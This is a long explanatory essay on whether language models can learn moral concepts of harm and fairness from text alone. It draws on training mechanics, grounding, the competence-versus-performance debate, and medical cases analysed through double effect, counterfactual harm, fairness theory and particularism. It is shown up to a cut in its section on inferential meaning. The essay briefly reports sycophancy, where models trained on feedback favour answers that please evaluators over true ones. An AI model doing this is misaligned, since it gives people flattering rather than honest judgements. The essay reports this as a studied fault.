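# Whether moral judgement about harm and fairness can be learned from text alone

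## What the question asks, and how a language model learns

Whether a computer program could learn moral judgement by reading is an old sort of question in philosophy, and large language models, programs that learn from enormous quantities of writing, have made it a question for experiment as well. Two sentences show what such a program would have to manage:

- He cut four inches into her abdomen as she lay in the alley, and took her purse.
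- He cut four inches into her abdomen as she lay under anaesthetic, and took out a tumour.

Suppose one sentence describes someone being wounded in an alley for her purse, and another describes the same wound being made under anaesthetic to remove a tumour. The first describes an assault and the second an operation, though neither contains the word "assault", "surgeon" or "consent". To tell them apart, a reader must know, among other things, that people under anaesthetic have usually agreed to be there and that removing a tumour can save a person's life. People have written most of this down somewhere. The dispute is over whether reading it is enough to apply words like "harm" and "unfair" as a competent person does, to cases that nobody has written about yet.

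### From next-word prediction to a chatbot

A language model begins as a very long list of numbers, its parameters, with random values. Engineers collect books, websites and academic writing and split the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Training then repeats a single routine an enormous number of times:

1. The program receives a stretch of text without its continuation, say "The surgeon removed the patient's".
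2. It calculates a probability for every token in its vocabulary. Suppose "appendix" gets 0.30 and "shoes" gets 0.02.
3. The training software checks which token the writer really used and computes a penalty, −ln p, where p is the probability that the program gave to that token. If the writer wrote "appendix", the penalty is about 1.2. If the writer wrote "shoes", it is about 3.9.
4. The software shifts every parameter a little, in whichever direction would have made the penalty smaller.

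This process is called pretraining. Nobody labels any of the text as right or wrong, and no step deals specifically with harm. But the penalty falls only if the program's probabilities reflect whatever makes one continuation more likely than another, and in writing about people that often includes the moral character of what has just happened. "Police" and "arrested" are likely after the sentence about the alley, while "ward" and "recovery" are more likely after the one about the anaesthetic, so a program that treats the two cuts alike will predict both continuations badly.

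According to IBM's *The AI ethics illusion*, models learn statistical patterns in this way, not formal rules of reasoning, and they learn how people typically talk about ethical questions because so much of the writing is about fairness, responsibility and harm. That is a fair description of the training, but much of the argument depends on whether training can produce more than this.

The linguistic idea behind language models is distributional learning, which means working out what a word means from the words that occur near it. *Diagnosing Moral Reasoning Acquisition in Language Models* (2025) traces the associated theory, distributional semantics, to work by Harris in 1954. For example, most readers who see the made-up word "blicket" in "The nurse sterilised the blicket" and "The blicket slipped and opened his thumb" can make a decent guess at what a blicket is, without a picture or a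 definition. A language model does something comparable with arithmetic. It stores each token as a list of numbers, called a vector, and training pushes tokens with similar surroundings towards similar vectors, so that "theft" and "robbery" end up close together.

However, as *An Essay concerning machine understanding* (2024) points out, similar patterns of occurrence can reveal that two words have similar meanings without revealing what those meanings are. Moral words pose an even more basic problem, because opposites also appear in similar contexts. People write "the verdict was fair" and "the verdict was unfair" in much the same places, so a learner that only measured how similar words' contexts are would struggle to distinguish praise from complaint.

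Current models do more than measure nearness. They recalculate each word's vector from the surrounding passage, so "cut" has a different vector in the alley than under the anaesthetic. Training a model to predict can also produce internal structure that nobody put there. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (Freire, Nahon and colleagues, 2026), a review of what people attribute to these systems, describes an experiment in which Li and colleagues trained a model only to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. The model developed an internal representation of the state of the board, and when the experimenters altered that representation, the model's behaviour changed with it. So a model that receives only strings of symbols can learn to track the situation they describe. It is unclear how far this result extends to harm, which is not confined to 64 squares and a short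 set of rules as Othello is.

Pretraining produces a base model, which continues text and does little else reliably. If it is given the question "Was the surgeon wrong to operate?", it may answer, add more exam questions, or write a forum argument on the subject. Developers turn the base model into a chatbot through further training, called post-training. They train it on example conversations. They also ask human raters to compare answers, then adjust the model to make the kind of answer the raters preferred more probable, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback. Finally, they set it tasks, such as repairing software, and reward success.

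Training on human feedback directly affects a model's moral answers, sometimes in ways its designers do not want. *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements* describes this training as shifting the model's probabilities towards desirable answers, and reports that encouraging responses to match users' beliefs has also led models to favour answers that appeal to evaluators over true ones. Researchers call this sycophancy, and it is an awkward fault in a moral conversation because agreement with the person asking may look like good judgement.

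Some developers train models directly on moral judgements supplied by people. *Diagnosing Moral Reasoning Acquisition in Language Models* describes early projects that fine-tuned models, meaning that they trained them further, on small selected collections of moral situations paired with judgements. A well-known example is Delphi, which its developers fine-tuned on five moral reasoning benchmarks. *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements* summarises work by Fraser and colleagues, who suggest that Delphi's principles match liberal Western views, with autonomy ahead of community and divinity. Delphi did literally learn from text, but that text already included the moral judgements it was meant to learn.

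### What "text alone" covers

"Text alone" here means learning only from written language, without images, a body, or the chance to act and see what happens.

A learner trained on text alone still learns from human experience second-hand, because the people who wrote the text had bodies, families and grievances, and wrote about them. Freire and colleagues describe text-based models as training on the linguistic traces of human practices without taking part in those practices in the same embodied way. The parties dispute whether the learner also needs some experience of its own.

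The definition also excludes human ratings, even when the rater reads only text, because a rating is a person's response to the model's own answer. Reading existing text doesn't provide that kind of correction.

By this standard, the leading chatbots of 2026 do not learn from text alone. Their developers also train them on images, human ratings and tasks in software environments, where the program acts and receives a result. If such a system judges a hard case well, nobody can tell from the answer alone which part of its training was responsible.

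Post-training may account for a good deal. The Decoder's *Same prompt, different morals* reports on Philosophy Bench, for which Benedict Brady put 100 everyday ethical dilemmas to models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. Anthropic's Opus 4.7 complied with only 24 percent of the requests that would have broken a deontological principle, that is, a principle of duty such as not lying. xAI's Grok 4.2 carried out ethically charged requests that other models refused. All four companies presumably pretrain on heavily overlapping bodies of text, so differences in post-training are the likelier explanation, although the benchmark was not built to separate the two. (Its scores also come from a majority vote of three models that were themselves among those tested, so the exact percentage deserves some caution.)

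Base models come closer to a clean test because they have had only pretraining, though even they have some contamination, since recent web text includes answers written by post-trained chatbots. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) asks whether structured moral representations can emerge from exposure to language without perception, embodiment or direct social interaction, and looks for structure already present in pretraining. The other good option is a matched comparison, in which an experimenter trains two models as similarly as possible, gives only one of them images, and attributes the remaining difference to the images.

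### Grounding and thick concepts

A word is grounded if something more than other words connects it to what it is about. The term comes from Stevan Harnad, who asked in 1990 how the symbols inside a machine could have meaning for the machine itself, rather than meaning that is merely "parasitic on the meanings in our heads". *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023) describes his example of a person trying to learn Chinese from a Chinese-to-Chinese dictionary. Every definition leads to more characters, so the learner can keep looking them up forever without finding out what any of them refers to. Harnad thought the problem could be solved, but only by basing the symbols on a different kind of representation, either analogues of sensory input or detectors for the features that members of a category share. His argument was aimed at the symbolic AI of his day, programs that manipulated symbols by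 explicit rules, so it does not automatically apply to networks that learn vectors, though some think it does apply to them. *A Primer on Computational Semantics for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) treats text as ungrounded for the same reason that symbols are: the word "chair" can stand in for chairs in conversation, but only for someone who already knows what the word stands for.

A thick concept describes and evaluates at once. "Cruel" is the standard example, since calling a remark cruel both describes and condemns it. *On the Computational Complexity of Ethics* (2023) gives "generous" and "selfish", which can describe whether someone shares food and also judge the behaviour as good or bad. *Making Intelligence* (2022) includes a non-moral example, health, which covers both an organism's condition and how desirable that condition is. Philosophers disagree about whether the description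 can be separated from the evaluation. If it can, a learner could pick up the description of cruelty from examples and add the judgement that it is bad afterwards. Others hold that nobody can tell which new acts count as cruel without understanding the point of condemning cruelty, so a learner who lacked the evaluation would eventually get the description wrong in some case that the examples did not cover. Harm and unfairness raise the same difficulty, which is one reason to be careful about what "learn" means.

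### Three meanings of "learning a moral concept"

People who argue about whether a model has learned what harm is may have quite different achievements in mind.

**Predicting people's verdicts.** On this reading, a model has learned the concept if it can predict what people would say about a case. Most people would say that the operation was acceptable and the attack in the alley was not, and the model gives the same answers. Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar argue in *Beyond Verdicts* that existing evaluations concentrate on checking whether models match human judgements. Matching them is a real skill, but a confidence trickster may have it, and so may an anthropologist studying a community whose morals she rejects.

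**Judging new cases for the relevant reasons.** If the patient had refused the operation the day before and the surgeon had operated anyway, the verdict should change because of the refusal. Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025) tried to measure something like this in *Discerning What Matters*. According to *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026), they scored how well models identified, weighed and combined the morally relevant features of a case, using ethicists as the standard of comparison.

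**Caring about the result.** Here the refusal has to affect what the learner wants and does. Freire and colleagues say that moral competence in a strong sense requires evaluation, motivation, responsibility and concern for others, and that current language models lack it. They add that humans, unlike models, make moral decisions that affect their own lives.

People, too, can have one of these achievements without another. A judge may weigh reasons well while feeling nothing for either party, and many warm-hearted people judge badly.

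In February 2026, the philosopher Julia Haas and colleagues from Google DeepMind and several universities published in *Nature* the best-known attempt to separate good answers from good judgement. They distinguish moral performance from moral competence. Co-author Joshua May told UAB Reporter (2026) that performance is producing morally appropriate outputs, and competence is producing them on the basis of morally relevant considerations. The terms adapt Noam Chomsky's distinction between what a speaker knows of a language and what the speaker says on a given occasion. Observers commonly attribute a person's moral performance to moral competence. Freire and colleagues warn that this inference is unsafe for a language model, which may produce the same output in another way.

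OKDIARIO's *El gran problema no es que la IA mienta*, a Spanish press report on the paper, illustrates the gap with a student who copies the correct answer from a neighbour in an examination, without using any knowledge of the subject. For a language model, the neighbour is the training text. May argues that models have in effect memorised the internet, including the moral test questions that experts devised and the commentary on the answers, so a correct reply to a famous dilemma may be recall. Haas and colleagues call this the facsimile problem and propose tests with unfamiliar cases to get round it.

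The distinction matters in practice. A student who copied will fail when the neighbour is absent, and a hospital that used a model to help allocate organs would want to know how it will behave on patients unlike any in the training text. Haas and colleagues therefore argue that competence is likely to be the best evidence of reliable performance at scale. In May's account, competence requires responsiveness to relevant reasons. The account does not mention concern for anybody, so a model could in principle meet it and still fall short of the strong sense that Freire and colleagues describe.

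Claims about what models have learned often shift between these meanings. *LLMs grasp morality in concept* (Pock, Ye and Moore, 2023) suggests that a language model already grasps morality as one of the constructions of human society, alongside gender and race. This is a weaker claim than saying the model has good judgement, since a model could grasp the construction and still give terrible advice. The legal scholar Ignacio Cofone told IBM that "what we are seeing is not moral reasoning", arguing that models predict the most plausible continuation of a prompt. That is true of their training, but it does not settle whether they reason morally, since the Othello model was also trained only to predict and still represented the board.

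People who hold the three main views therefore give different answers partly because they mean different things by "learn". Those who think text is enough usually mean learning to give verdicts, or to judge by relevant reasons, and they can concede that the model does not care. Those who think moral concepts need experience may require that the learner's words be tied to the things they name, or that the learner have something at stake, so a high score on a test of verdicts will not persuade them. Those who doubt that there is a single judgement to learn ask whose verdicts the model is predicting, and who decided which reasons were relevant.

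Agreeing on a definition would not settle everything, because people disagree even when they are plainly discussing judgement by relevant reasons. May does not believe current AI systems have moral competence, though he allows that future ones might. Cosmos Institute's *Are Frontier Models Good at Ethics?* describes today's systems as probably better at moral reasoning than the median human.

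## Why no short rule says what is harmful or fair

If one sentence could state what makes an act harmful, a programmer could give a machine that sentence, and what the machine had learned by reading would matter much less. Surgery to remove a tumour damages the patient's body without harming the patient, so harm can't simply mean bodily damage, the obvious definition. Medical cases are still convenient for finding a better rule, because the same injury occurs in many circumstances and we can change one circumstance at a time.

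### Four medical cases

A surgeon amputates a leg because gangrene is spreading from it and will kill the patient within days. The patient will miss the leg, but almost everybody would call the operation a rescue. Now suppose the surgeon knew of a drug that would have saved the leg as well as the life, and amputated because it was quicker. The cut is the same and the patient still survives, yet the operation has become an outrage, and the only new feature is the alternative. Consent matters here as it did with the tumour: if the patient has refused, the surgeon wrongs her by operating, even though he saves her life. (Whether he also harms her is a harder question, and people who agree that he acted wrongly may disagree about it.)

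Chemotherapy drugs poison cells that divide quickly, both in the tumour and in the hair, gut and bone marrow. An oncologist who prescribes them may make a patient ill for months, which is usually justified on the grounds that the same patient may live longer. Suppose the oncologist raises the dose beyond what could help this patient, to learn something useful for future ones. Most people would condemn the doctor, even though future patients may gain far more than this one loses, because the benefit goes to someone else. Many would relent if the patient had knowingly volunteered for a trial.

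But a rule that the sufferer must also be the one who gains would prohibit some vaccines. Suppose a disease kills 1,000 in every million children, and a vaccine prevents all of those deaths but causes a fatal reaction in one child per million. That child almost certainly gains nothing. People accept the vaccine partly because nobody can identify the child in advance, and every child's risk of death falls from one in a thousand to one in a million. Now suppose officials could make the vaccine only by killing one child in every million, chosen by lottery, for the ingredients. The number of deaths and every child's odds would be the same, but hardly anybody would allow it, because the officials would now intend the child's death as a means of making the vaccine.

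Counting lives also fails as a rule in the case of a surgeon with five patients who will die without new organs. A healthy man whose organs would suit all five comes in for a check-up, and killing him would save a net four lives. His consent would be enough for the surgeon to take a single kidney, and hospitals do take kidneys from living donors who gain nothing medically. But most people would say that the surgeon must refuse to take his heart, even if he begged. Yet they admire a soldier who throws himself on a grenade to protect his friends. The doctor's role seems to make the difference, since patients can trust surgeons to operate on them only if surgeons do not kill patients, however good the cause.

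Even a longer rule that combines these features would forbid acceptable medical treatment. Suppose the rule is "never injure a patient unless she agrees, she benefits, no gentler treatment would work and you do not intend the injury." This would forbid operating on a living donor, because the donor does not benefit. It would also forbid vaccinating a baby or operating on an unconscious patient after a car crash, because neither agrees. A surgeon could not amputate a gangrenous leg, because she intends to remove it.

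### The doctrine of double effect

Philosophers have a well-known principle about intention, the doctrine of double effect, and usually credit it to Thomas Aquinas. He argued that people may kill an attacker in self-defence if they intend to save their own lives and use no more force than they need. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect*, later versions all emphasise the difference between causing a grave harm as a side effect of pursuing something good and causing it as a means. In 1949 Joseph Mangan gave four conditions under which a person may do something that has both a good and a bad effect:

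1. The act is good in itself, or at least neutral.
2. The person intends the good effect and not the bad one.
3. The bad effect is not the means to the good one.
4. There is a serious enough reason for allowing the bad effect.

The ordinary vaccine passes because nobody wants the fatal reaction, the reaction does nothing to protect the other children, and saving a thousand lives is a serious reason to vaccinate. Chemotherapy passes too, since losing hair does not shrink a tumour. The transplant surgeon fails on the third condition, because the healthy man's death is how the five get their organs.

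Amputation is a more awkward case because the surgeon stops the gangrene by removing the leg, so a strict reading of the third condition would forbid the operation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats this as a misreading. On its account, surgeons may amputate to save lives while regretting the disability they cause, and the ban on harmful means applies to particularly grave acts such as killing. That is sensible, but anyone applying the conditions must already know which harms are grave enough. Defenders of the doctrine also say that a surgeon performing a dangerous operation foresees the risk of death without intending it. The encyclopedia replies that the surgeon deliberately exposes the patient to one risk of death to remove a larger one, so the risk is part of the means. If so, double effect cannot explain why the operation is permissible.

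Finding out what somebody intended is also a problem. Joshua Knobe's research suggests that people are more likely to call a result intentional when they disapprove of it. If a man diverts a runaway trolley away from a rare wildflower and onto a track worker, many people will be tempted to say that he meant to kill the worker. If he diverts the same trolley to save five people, the worker's death sounds like a side effect, even though the steering and the death are the same. If people decide what was intended partly by deciding what was wrong, the doctrine cannot supply the moral judgement, because applying it already requires one.

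Mangan's fourth condition has the opposite fault of being too accommodating. Critics complain that "serious enough reason" is vague, and that the verdict really depends on whatever explains why a reason is serious enough.

The doctrine's most familiar medical example also depends on a mistake. A doctor gives a dying patient enough morphine to relieve pain, foreseeing but not intending that it will hasten death. Palliative care specialists have repeatedly said that opioids, used properly, rarely hasten death, and the encyclopedia warns that believing they do may lead doctors to leave pain untreated. The example also leaves out the patient's wishes about living longer, which do not fit naturally under any of the four conditions. Someone who learned medical ethics from this example would learn a reasonable distinction, but also a false and rather dangerous belief about morphine.

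### Being better off without it

Another approach defines harm by the difference an act makes to the person, regardless of intention. *Counterfactual harm* (Richens, Beard and Thompson, 2022) describes the counterfactual comparative account as the most widely accepted definition of harm. On this account, an event harms someone overall if and only if she would have been better off had it not happened, and benefits her if she would have been worse off.

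Suppose life with two legs scores 100 for our patient, life with one leg scores 70, and death scores 0. The amputation leaves her at 70. If she would have died without it, it benefits her by 70. If the surgeon would otherwise have given her the drug that saved her leg, it harms her by 30. The account gives the right answer in both cases without relying on what the surgeon was thinking.

When a surgeon amputates a patient's leg to save her life, losing the leg is still bad for her. Philosophers call this a pro tanto harm, meaning a harm in one respect even if the act benefits the person overall. Without this idea, it would be hard to explain why the surgeon should regret a successful amputation, or why he should have looked for a gentler treatment first.

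The difficulty is in the word "without". Richens and colleagues write the harm of an action, in a simple case where the outcomes are certain, as

harm = max(0, U(default) − U(actual)),

where U is how well off the person is and the default is whatever action one chooses for comparison. In one of their examples, Alice does not give Bob a set of golf clubs that he would have enjoyed. If the default is that she gives him the clubs, she has harmed him, which is absurd. If Alice is a shop assistant and Bob has already paid, the same default seems exactly right. In another example, a bystander who does not treat a dying patient merely fails to benefit him, whereas the harm done by a doctor who neglects her duty depends on a comparison with the treatment she should have given.

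The authors offer no general method for choosing the default. They regard the freedom to choose as an advantage, and say that the default is only a point of comparison and need not be the morally preferable act. That is reasonable, but in the golf example they choose the default by asking what Alice owes Bob, so someone has to answer a moral question before doing the subtraction.

### Two drugs with the same survival rate

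Their main medical example shows why someone might put up with this. Without treatment, half of the patients with a certain disease recover and half die. Doctors have two drugs. The safe drug cures 60 percent of patients and does nothing to the rest, who recover or die as they would have anyway. The risky drug cures 80 percent and kills 20 percent through an allergic reaction.

With the safe drug, 60 percent recover because of the cure and half of the remaining 40 percent recover unaided, which makes 80 percent. With the risky drug, 80 percent recover as well. The difference appears only when one asks what would have happened to the same patients without treatment:

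| Among 100 patients | Safe drug | Risky drug |
|---|---|---|
| Would have recovered anyway, and recover | 50 | 40 |
| Would have died, but recover | 30 | 40 |
| Would have recovered, but die | 0 | 10 |
| Would have died anyway, and die | 20 | 10 |

Two drugs can have the same survival rate even if one saves ten more people than the other, because it also kills ten who would have lived. Richens and colleagues say that doctors systematically favour the safer drug, a preference that survival rates alone could not explain.

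The figure of ten is based on the assumption that the allergy is unrelated to whether a patient would have recovered alone, so half of the 20 percent who are allergic would have recovered. If the allergy occurred only in people whom the disease would have killed anyway, the risky drug would harm nobody by this measure. If it occurred only in people who would have recovered, the drug would harm 20 in every 100. Eighty patients would survive in each case, so a trial that only counted survivors could not distinguish the cases without knowledge of how the drug and the disease work.

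The paper also proves that a learning algorithm which considers only outcomes, and cannot reason about what would have happened otherwise, will follow needlessly harmful policies after certain changes in its circumstances. A learner therefore needs more than a record of which treatments go with which results. It could still learn about harm by reading, since a pharmacology textbook can explain the allergy in words.

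The answer here also depends on the default. The safe drug harms nobody compared with no treatment, but it harms 16 patients in every 100 compared with the risky drug, again assuming independence. This is because 20 in every 100 die on the safe drug, and four-fifths of those would have survived on the risky one. By the same reasoning, the risky drug harms 16 in every 100 compared with the safe one.

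Even after settling the default, a doctor has to decide how much worse it is to kill a patient than to fail to save one. Richens and colleagues subtract an extra penalty of λ times the harm, where λ measures how averse the doctor is to causing it. Suppose an improved version of the risky drug cures 85 percent of patients and kills 15 percent, half of whom would have lived. It scores 0.85 − 0.075λ against 0.80 for the safe drug, so the doctor should switch only if λ is below two-thirds. The formula usefully makes the disagreement precise, but two conscientious doctors could still choose different values of λ.

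### Pre-emption

The original risky drug kills 20 people in every 100, but on the counterfactual account it harms only ten of them. The disease would have killed the other ten anyway, so the drug leaves them no worse off if all that matters is whether they survive. A finer measure could count the weeks of life they lost. But even if the disease would have killed them a minute later, most people would still think the drug harmed them, because the drug killed them.

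This is the problem of pre-emption, in which one cause acts before another that would have had the same result. In *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022) discuss a case in which Batman dies of a heart attack just before a cannonball would have killed him. He would have been no better off without the heart attack, so on the counterfactual account it did not harm him. They conclude that the account fails for the same reason that "it would not have happened otherwise" fails as a definition of causation. They propose representing death by heart attack and death by cannonball as separate events in a causal model, and asking which one actually caused the bad outcome.

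Richens and colleagues object that the definition Beckers and colleagues use counts too many people as having done harm. They imagine a soldier drowning in a river while an officer watches from the bank. If the officer attempts a rescue, one enemy sharpshooter will shoot the soldier, and if the officer stays on the bank, another will. He stays, and the soldier dies. The definition allows us to imagine a rescue while holding fixed that the first sharpshooter did not fire, in which case the soldier lives. It therefore implies that the officer harmed the soldier, although nothing the officer could have done would have saved him.

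Richens and colleagues prefer to separate the direct effect of an act from the effects that pass through other people's choices. Say that Alice robs Bob a moment before Eve would have done. Leaving aside what Alice's theft did to Eve's plans, Bob is worse off for it, so Alice harmed him directly. That seems right, until one compares two further cases that the authors describe:

- Alice steals $1 from Bob, and this happens to stop Eve from stealing the $2 he was carrying.
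- Eve is about to torture Bob to death, and Alice, who is too far away to stop her, shoots him so that he dies painlessly.

The causal equations are the same for the theft and the shooting. In both, Alice's act has a bad direct effect on Bob but leaves him better off than Eve would have. Yet many people would say that Alice harmed Bob by robbing him but not by shooting him. The paper accepts both judgements, using the direct effect for the theft and the total effect for the shooting. It concludes that "did Alice harm Bob?" has no single answer until one specifies which kind of harm one means. A competent person makes that choice without noticing, presumably by considering why Alice acted, but nothing in the equations would lead a machine to do the same.

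Beckers and colleagues say that people cannot properly debate such questions without making the causal structure explicit, and the two-drug example supports this. They do not claim that causal models settle the questions on their own.

### One kidney and two patients

Fairness has a similar problem, with the added complication that there is more than one person to think about. Suppose that a hospital has one kidney and two patients who could use it:

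- Irene is 66. Her dialysis is failing and she will probably live for six months without a transplant, or five years with one. She started dialysis five years ago but joined the waiting list only last year.
- Daniel is 35. He can expect ten more years on dialysis, or 25 with a transplant. He started dialysis and joined the list two years ago.

Four simple rules, all of which sound fair, give different answers:

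| Rule | Who gets the kidney | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Greatest need | Irene | She will die much sooner without it |
| Greatest benefit | Daniel | He gains 15 years and she gains four and a half |
| Longest wait | Irene or Daniel | She has been on dialysis longer, he has been on the list longer |
| Lottery | Either | Each has an equal chance |

Even the waiting-time rule, which looked the most mechanical, needs a decision about when the waiting time starts. Most people would count from the start of dialysis if Irene joined the list late because her doctor forgot to refer her, but they might not if she had decided against a transplant and then changed her mind.

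The philosopher John Broome offered a more general theory in "Fairness" (1990). He distinguished claims, which are reasons to give a person something because it is owed to her, from other reasons to give it to her, such as the good it would do. He argued that fairness requires satisfying people's claims in proportion to their strength. This explains the appeal of lotteries. A kidney can't be divided, but if Irene's claim is twice as strong as Daniel's, the hospital can give her a two-thirds chance of getting it. Critics reply that such weights are nearly impossible to work out, and the theory does not settle whether having six months to live gives someone a stronger claim than having spent two years on the waiting list.

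Broome's theory also implies that one can be perfectly fair without helping anybody. In a passage quoted in *Treating Broome Fairly*, he says that fairness is complete if all the candidates get the same quantity, even if that quantity is "none at all". So if Irene and Daniel have equal claims, the hospital could be perfectly fair to them by throwing the kidney away. It obviously should not do that, and Broome can agree, because he holds that fairness is only one of the things that matter. In *Kamm on fairness*, Broome (1998) argues that when one can save either five people or one, the only fair procedure is to toss a coin, but one should save the five without tossing it because the greater good overrides fairness.

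Many people would call saving the five fair because they think it is right, and ordinary English allows that. In Broome's narrower sense, saving the five is unfair, which makes the conflict between fairness and doing the most good easier to see. *Fairness versus doing the most good* (Broome, 1994) applies this sense to medical rationing, using Oregon's rationing plan and its treatment of disabled people as the example. If a treatment adds fewer healthy years to the life of someone who is already disabled, a plan that only maximises healthy years will give that person lower priority. That person could understandably see this as unfair even if the calculation is correct.

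### Ross's duties and Dancy's objection

In 1930, W. D. Ross responded to conflicts like these by giving up the search for a single principle and listing several prima facie duties, among them keeping promises, showing gratitude, helping people and not injuring them. Each always counts, but another may outweigh it. The surgeon amputating a gangrenous leg has a duty not to injure and a duty to help, and the duty to help is weightier. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism and Moral Generalism* (2016), Ross did not think it useful to look for exceptionless principles about what to do when duties conflict. So a learner who accepted his list would know which duties to consider but would still have to judge how much each one weighs in a given case.

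Jonathan Dancy, the best-known defender of moral particularism, denies that even the list is reliable. He argues that a feature that counts in favour of an act in one case may count against it in another, or not count at all, a view he calls holism about reasons. The fact that a remark is funny is often a reason to make it, but at a funeral it may be a reason to keep quiet. Similarly, pain is normally a reason to avoid a procedure, but a dentist looking for an infected tooth presses on each one because pressing on the infected one will hurt.

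Holists also distinguish reasons from the conditions that let them count. A tumour is a reason to operate. The patient's consent is arguably not a further reason, since nobody operates on people because they have agreed to it, but without it the tumour gives the surgeon no reason to operate. Dancy calls such a condition an enabler. He also describes defeaters, which cancel a reason, and other features that strengthen or weaken one. He thinks even thick concepts such as justice mostly vary in this way, so an act's being just need not always count in its favour.

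According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism*, the strongest defensible version of particularism allows that there may be some moral principles but holds that good moral judgement does not depend on them. On this view, principles are at best crutches, and may lead people who use them into error.

Holism does not by itself rule out moral principles, because reasons might change direction from case to case in a regular way that someone could write down. On one reading, Kant thought that a person's happiness counts in favour of an act when the happiness is compatible with the moral law and otherwise counts for nothing. This view is holistic, but it can still be stated as a principle. Dancy answers that if reasons are holistic, any principles that fit them would be "cosmic accidents".

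### Whether there must be a pattern

Jackson, Pettit and Smith (2000), in *Ethical Particularism and Patterns*, give a more direct reason to believe in principles. Their example is a verdict that changes twice. We hear that somebody broke a promise and think that it was wrong. We learn that breaking it saved a life, and decide that it was right. Then we discover that many more people died as a result, and go back to our first opinion. Dancy could use the same story to illustrate holism, but they think that such changes must follow a pattern, because otherwise nobody could have learned to make them. The argument goes roughly like this:

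1. Two acts cannot differ morally unless they also differ in some way that one could describe without moral words.
2. People learn "right" and "wrong" from a finite number of cases, and go on to apply the words to new ones.
3. If right acts had nothing in common at the level of plain description, no finite set of cases could show a learner how to go on.
4. So right acts do have something in common at that level, and a statement of it would be a moral principle.

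This is a good argument against the view that moral judgement is a series of unconnected insights, but it does not show that the pattern behind our judgements is short or that anybody could state it. The pattern might involve hundreds of features that modify one another, which would explain why attempts to define harm keep running into exceptions. Similarly, people who have never studied grammar can tell that a sentence is ungrammatical, and linguists assume that rules underlie this ability even where they have yet to write them down.

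The particularist's best reply is to the third step. John McDowell and others have argued that the things an evaluative word applies to may be "shapeless" in descriptive terms. Mocking a stammer, leaving a dog in a hot car and reading out a private letter are all cruel, but perhaps nothing else unites them. A child can still learn the word from a few examples because she already minds being hurt and laughed at, and can see what the examples have in common from the point of view of someone who minds. On this view there is a pattern to learn, but a learner without those concerns would not find it in the descriptions, however many it received. A particularist may add that people can learn a skill from examples without learning a principle, as they do when they learn to recognise faces.

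Generalists reply that even if nobody could work out a descriptive definition of "cruel" from the meaning of the word, somebody who had the complete collection of cruel acts might still discover what they share. To exclude this, the particularist has to show that the acts have no descriptive pattern at all. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that settling the matter would seem to take more than armchair theorising about moral concepts. If a learner with no concerns of its own applied "cruel" correctly to unfamiliar cases, that would be some evidence against McDowell's side. It would not be conclusive, because people write down their verdicts along with their descriptions, and the learner might have picked up the pattern from the verdicts.

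## The view that text is enough

People who think that text is enough would say that learning from written verdicts is legitimate because people learn morality in much the same way. Adults teach it largely by talking. A father who makes his daughter give back a toy usually tells her why, and if she says she only borrowed it, he explains what borrowing involves. Medical students learn about consent from lectures, case reports and court judgments, without having to operate on an unwilling patient. A judge who decides a negligence case against a surgeon writes down what happened, what the surgeon said in his defence and which of his excuses the court accepted, and often adds how different facts would have changed the result.

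If Jackson, Pettit and Smith are correct that moral verdicts must follow a pattern, libraries contain an enormous number of examples of it. Many of these examples explain why an act is right or wrong, which gives a reader much more than a label for each act.

### Predicting what the family did

On this view, ordinary next-word prediction comes close to testing a model on consent, although pretraining never does so explicitly. For example, the next word in "The surgeon took off his leg, and the family" depends heavily on what came before the sentence. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose that writers always continue with "thanked" or "sued", and that each of these four passages precedes the sentence equally often. The percentages are illustrative.

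| Passage before the sentence | "thanked" | "sued" |
|---|---|---|
| The gangrene would have killed him, and he agreed to the operation. | 90% | 10% |
| A drug would have saved the leg, but nobody told him so, and he agreed to the operation. | 20% | 80% |
| The gangrene would have killed him, but he had refused the operation. | 30% | 70% |
| A drug would have saved the leg, and he had refused the operation. | 10% | 90% |

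The training penalty, −ln p, depends on how much of this the model takes into account:

- A model that ignores the earlier passage can do no better than give "thanked" its overall share, 37.5 percent. Its average penalty is 0.66.
- A model that registers only whether the patient agreed can give "thanked" 55 percent if he did and 20 percent if he did not. Its average penalty is 0.59.
- A model that also registers whether the operation was necessary can match all four rows, and its average penalty is 0.44.

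Training therefore pushes the model to register both facts. The model also has to learn how they combine, because in the table necessity raises the share of grateful families by 70 points if the patient agreed, but by only 20 if he refused. Consent here works much like one of Dancy's enablers.

Real families also weep, move house and say nothing, so the signal in any single sentence is much weaker than in this example, but pretraining uses a very large number of sentences. A model could still get most of the benefit by learning that "refused" tends to come before "sued". That shortcut fails if the patient refused a second opinion and begged for the operation, or if he refused while delirious, having told his wife that morning to let the doctors do whatever they had to. The more varied the text, the more prediction errors the shortcut causes. Experiments are needed to determine whether real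 text is varied enough to make tracking consent the better solution.

A second difficulty is that the model predicts the family's behaviour, and families sometimes sue good surgeons and thank bad ones. If the surgeon lied about the drug, the family may still thank him. To predict that, the model has to track what they believed, which is psychology rather than ethics. A defender of the view can answer that other people write about the same events. A tribunal suspends the surgeon, a columnist says that he had no right to do it, and the widow changes her mind when she reads the medical notes. A model that predicts all these reactions well would probably need to represent what the surgeon did, as well as what each person thought of it.

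The right continuation of a sentence also depends on the kind of writing. A poster by Pock and colleagues gives the example of "stealing is", which a moralist might finish with "bad" and a dictionary with "taking others' property". A model trained on both kinds of writing learns both the verdict and the description as continuations of the same words. Text contains little about matters too obvious to write down, but people do write about excuses, exceptions and hard cases.

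### Knowing what follows from "unfair"

Someone could accept all of this and still say that the words mean nothing to the model. To answer, a defender of the view needs a theory of meaning on which knowing how to use a word in reasoning is enough to understand it. The American philosopher Wilfrid Sellars developed such a theory in the 1950s, and Robert Brandom extended it in *Making It Explicit* (1994). On their account, a word's meaning is its inferential role, which consists of what supports applying the word, what follows from applying it and what applying it rules out. Brandom contrasts a person with a parrot trained to squawk "red" at red things. However reliable the parrot is, it doesn't know that red things are coloured, or that something red all over isn't green, so it has no concept of red.

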